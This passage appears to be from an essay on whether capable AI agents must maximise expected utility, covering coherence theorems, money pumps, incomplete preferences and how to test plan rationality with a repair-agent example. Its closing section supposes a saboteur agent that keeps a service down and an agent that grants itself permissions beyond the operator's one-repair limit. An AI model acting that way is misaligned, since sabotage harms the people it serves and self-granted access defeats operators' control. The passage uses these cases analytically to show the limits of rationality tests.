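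They also argue that norms for changing beliefs, such as Bayes' rule, don't yet apply to language models, because it isn't clear what would count as evidence for one. When engineers retrain a model to correct a false belief, the change comes from outside and isn't a response to reasons. This argument is persuasive for a model's trained parameters, but much less so for an instance working on a task. When a diagnostic reading enters a repair agent's context window, it affects the agent's later reasoning and actions, and bears on a question the agent is trying to answer. That seems to be enough for the reading to count as evidence.

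### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Plan rationality also assumes that expected utility is the right standard for an agent's preferences. Many writers on AI safety have argued that capable agents will have to meet it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes people whose preferences go in a circle and who waste their time on taxi rides between cities. He presents this as one instance of a large family of "coherence theorems", which connect avoiding self-defeating behaviour to having consistent preferences. The argument for AI agents runs roughly as follows:

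1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse in some respect it cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents won't choose dominated strategies.
3. Therefore they will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes the opening premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but neither their theorem nor Savage's mentions dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, but it assumes that the agent can rank its options.

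The disputed axiom is completeness, which requires that an agent, given any two options, either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You might not prefer either one. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference with the extra dollar, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

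Defenders of completeness argue for it with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it started with. Suppose the repair agent has no settled view of how bad a delay is, so that any penalty from 5 to 25 seems reasonable for running the diagnostic. At a belief of 0.7, running the diagnostic and following the result is worth between 65 and 85, and repairing the configuration at once is worth 70, so the agent has a gap between them. It gives up the immediate repair and starts the diagnostic. Halfway through, it cancels the diagnostic and repairs the configuration, which is now worth 68 because of the delay. Neither switch went against its preferences, but it has ended up with 68 when it could have had 70.

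Thornley replies that the agent need not make both switches. It can follow a rule never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After turning down an immediate repair worth 70, it would refuse the same repair at 68 and finish the diagnostic.

He argues that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose the rule did force the agent to take an option it liked less than another available one. The rule must have excluded the better option for being worse than something the agent had turned down earlier. By transitivity, the forced option would also be worse than what the agent turned down. Every option ahead would then be worse than the one it turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned that one down.

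*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the simpler objection that an agent with circular preferences pays for each trade only if it treats every choice as its last. If it looks at the whole series of offers before it starts, it can choose the final outcome it wants and refuse to pay for the other trades.

#### The case for the coherence arguments

A critic responding to Thornley says that theorems always have assumptions, and that an informal summary can't list all of them. The critic also offers a small theorem of the disputed kind, about an agent that can state how much it would pay to move from any situation to any other. If no series of moves can drain the agent's money, it can't be willing to pay for all three moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Thornley accepts the proof but says it rules out only circular preferences. The critic agrees that the theorem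 assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. The two end up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers made an error.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the most systematic defence. He claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a more qualified argument for continuity. Together these axioms imply expected utility theory. His conclusion is about what rationality requires, not how AI agents will behave. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so those arguments also depend on whether an agent may reasonably use a rule like the one above.

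Coherence arguments may still support a weaker claim. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, holds that they give a reason to expect AI agents to become more goal-directed, meaning that the agents consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. This tendency doesn't depend on a theorem, because developers who notice agents wasting resources by reversing their decisions will probably train them to stop.

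Thornley's rule may bring an agent closer to having complete preferences. Once the repair agent has turned down the immediate repair, it acts for the rest of the run as if it preferred the diagnostic to any worse version of that repair. This apparent preference depends on what the agent turned down earlier, and in another run the agent could just as reasonably show the opposite preference. An observer who assumes the agent has one fixed utility function will see a contradiction between the two runs.

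*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) criticises the argument more broadly. In a summary of the paper, Harris lists three claims that would let us predict what advanced AI will do: that it will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. Bales rejects all three. AI might not avoid every form of exploitation, partly because a weakness does no harm if nobody offers the trades that would exploit it, and removing it might take a lot of resources. Prediction is also difficult because any behaviour can maximise expected utility if there are no limits on what an agent's utility may depend on. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his own model of AI agents, but he calls it a substantive assumption and says he is sceptical of the exploitation argument for it.

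Money pumps show that an agent with incomplete preferences needs some way to keep its choices consistent over time, but on the evidence so far they don't show that capable agents must maximise expected utility.

#### Testing an agent with incomplete preferences

Some tests would automatically penalise an agent with preferential gaps. The benchmark in *Rationality Report Cards* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) is based on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and counts the ability to state a preference or indifference between two options as part of rationality. Users can change how it scores each element, so someone who thinks preferential gaps are reasonable could leave that element out.

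A test of plan rationality can allow for gaps by using a set of utility functions in place of one. A plan then fails only if another available plan is better according to every function in the set. For the agent that accepts any cost from 5 to 25 for the diagnostic, the plan to run it and follow the result passes, and so does the plan to repair the configuration immediately. The other four plans fail because each is worth less than the immediate repair at every cost in the range.

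Here the range describes the agent's own preferences. In the earlier example, the agent had a definite cost, but the tester knew only that it lay within certain bounds. The calculation is similar, but asking more questions will narrow the range only if the agent has a definite cost to report.

The tester also has to look at the whole run. The agent that started the diagnostic and then cancelled it made two acceptable choices, so a check of each step alone would find nothing wrong. The tester can find the loss of 2 by comparing the final result with the options the agent had at the start.

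### True beliefs, good aims and safe conduct

An agent can pass all these tests and still be wrong about the world, like the mistaken agent that rolled back an update when the database had failed. It can also pass them with bad aims. Andrews warns that a model can meet every condition for maximising expected utility and still have beliefs and goals that "could be terrible". Suppose a saboteur wants the service to stay down and believes the probability of a configuration fault is 0.7. Its best plan is to run the diagnostic and do the opposite of what it indicates, which keeps the service down 90% of the time. This plan has zero regret under the saboteur's own preferences, but a regret of 80, the highest of the six plans, under the payoffs of an agent that wants to restore the service. A less rational saboteur that repaired the configuration at once would leave the service down only 30% of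 the time, so making its plans more rational would make it more harmful.

An agent can act unsafely even when it aims to restore the service. Suppose the operator allows one repair, but the agent could give itself permission to make two. It could then repair both parts without running the diagnostic and expect a payoff of 100. If the stated payoffs don't account for permissions, and the tester counts the two-repair plan as available, the plan that stays within the operator's limit is worth 80 and has a regret of 20, so the tester would count keeping to the limit as a mistake.
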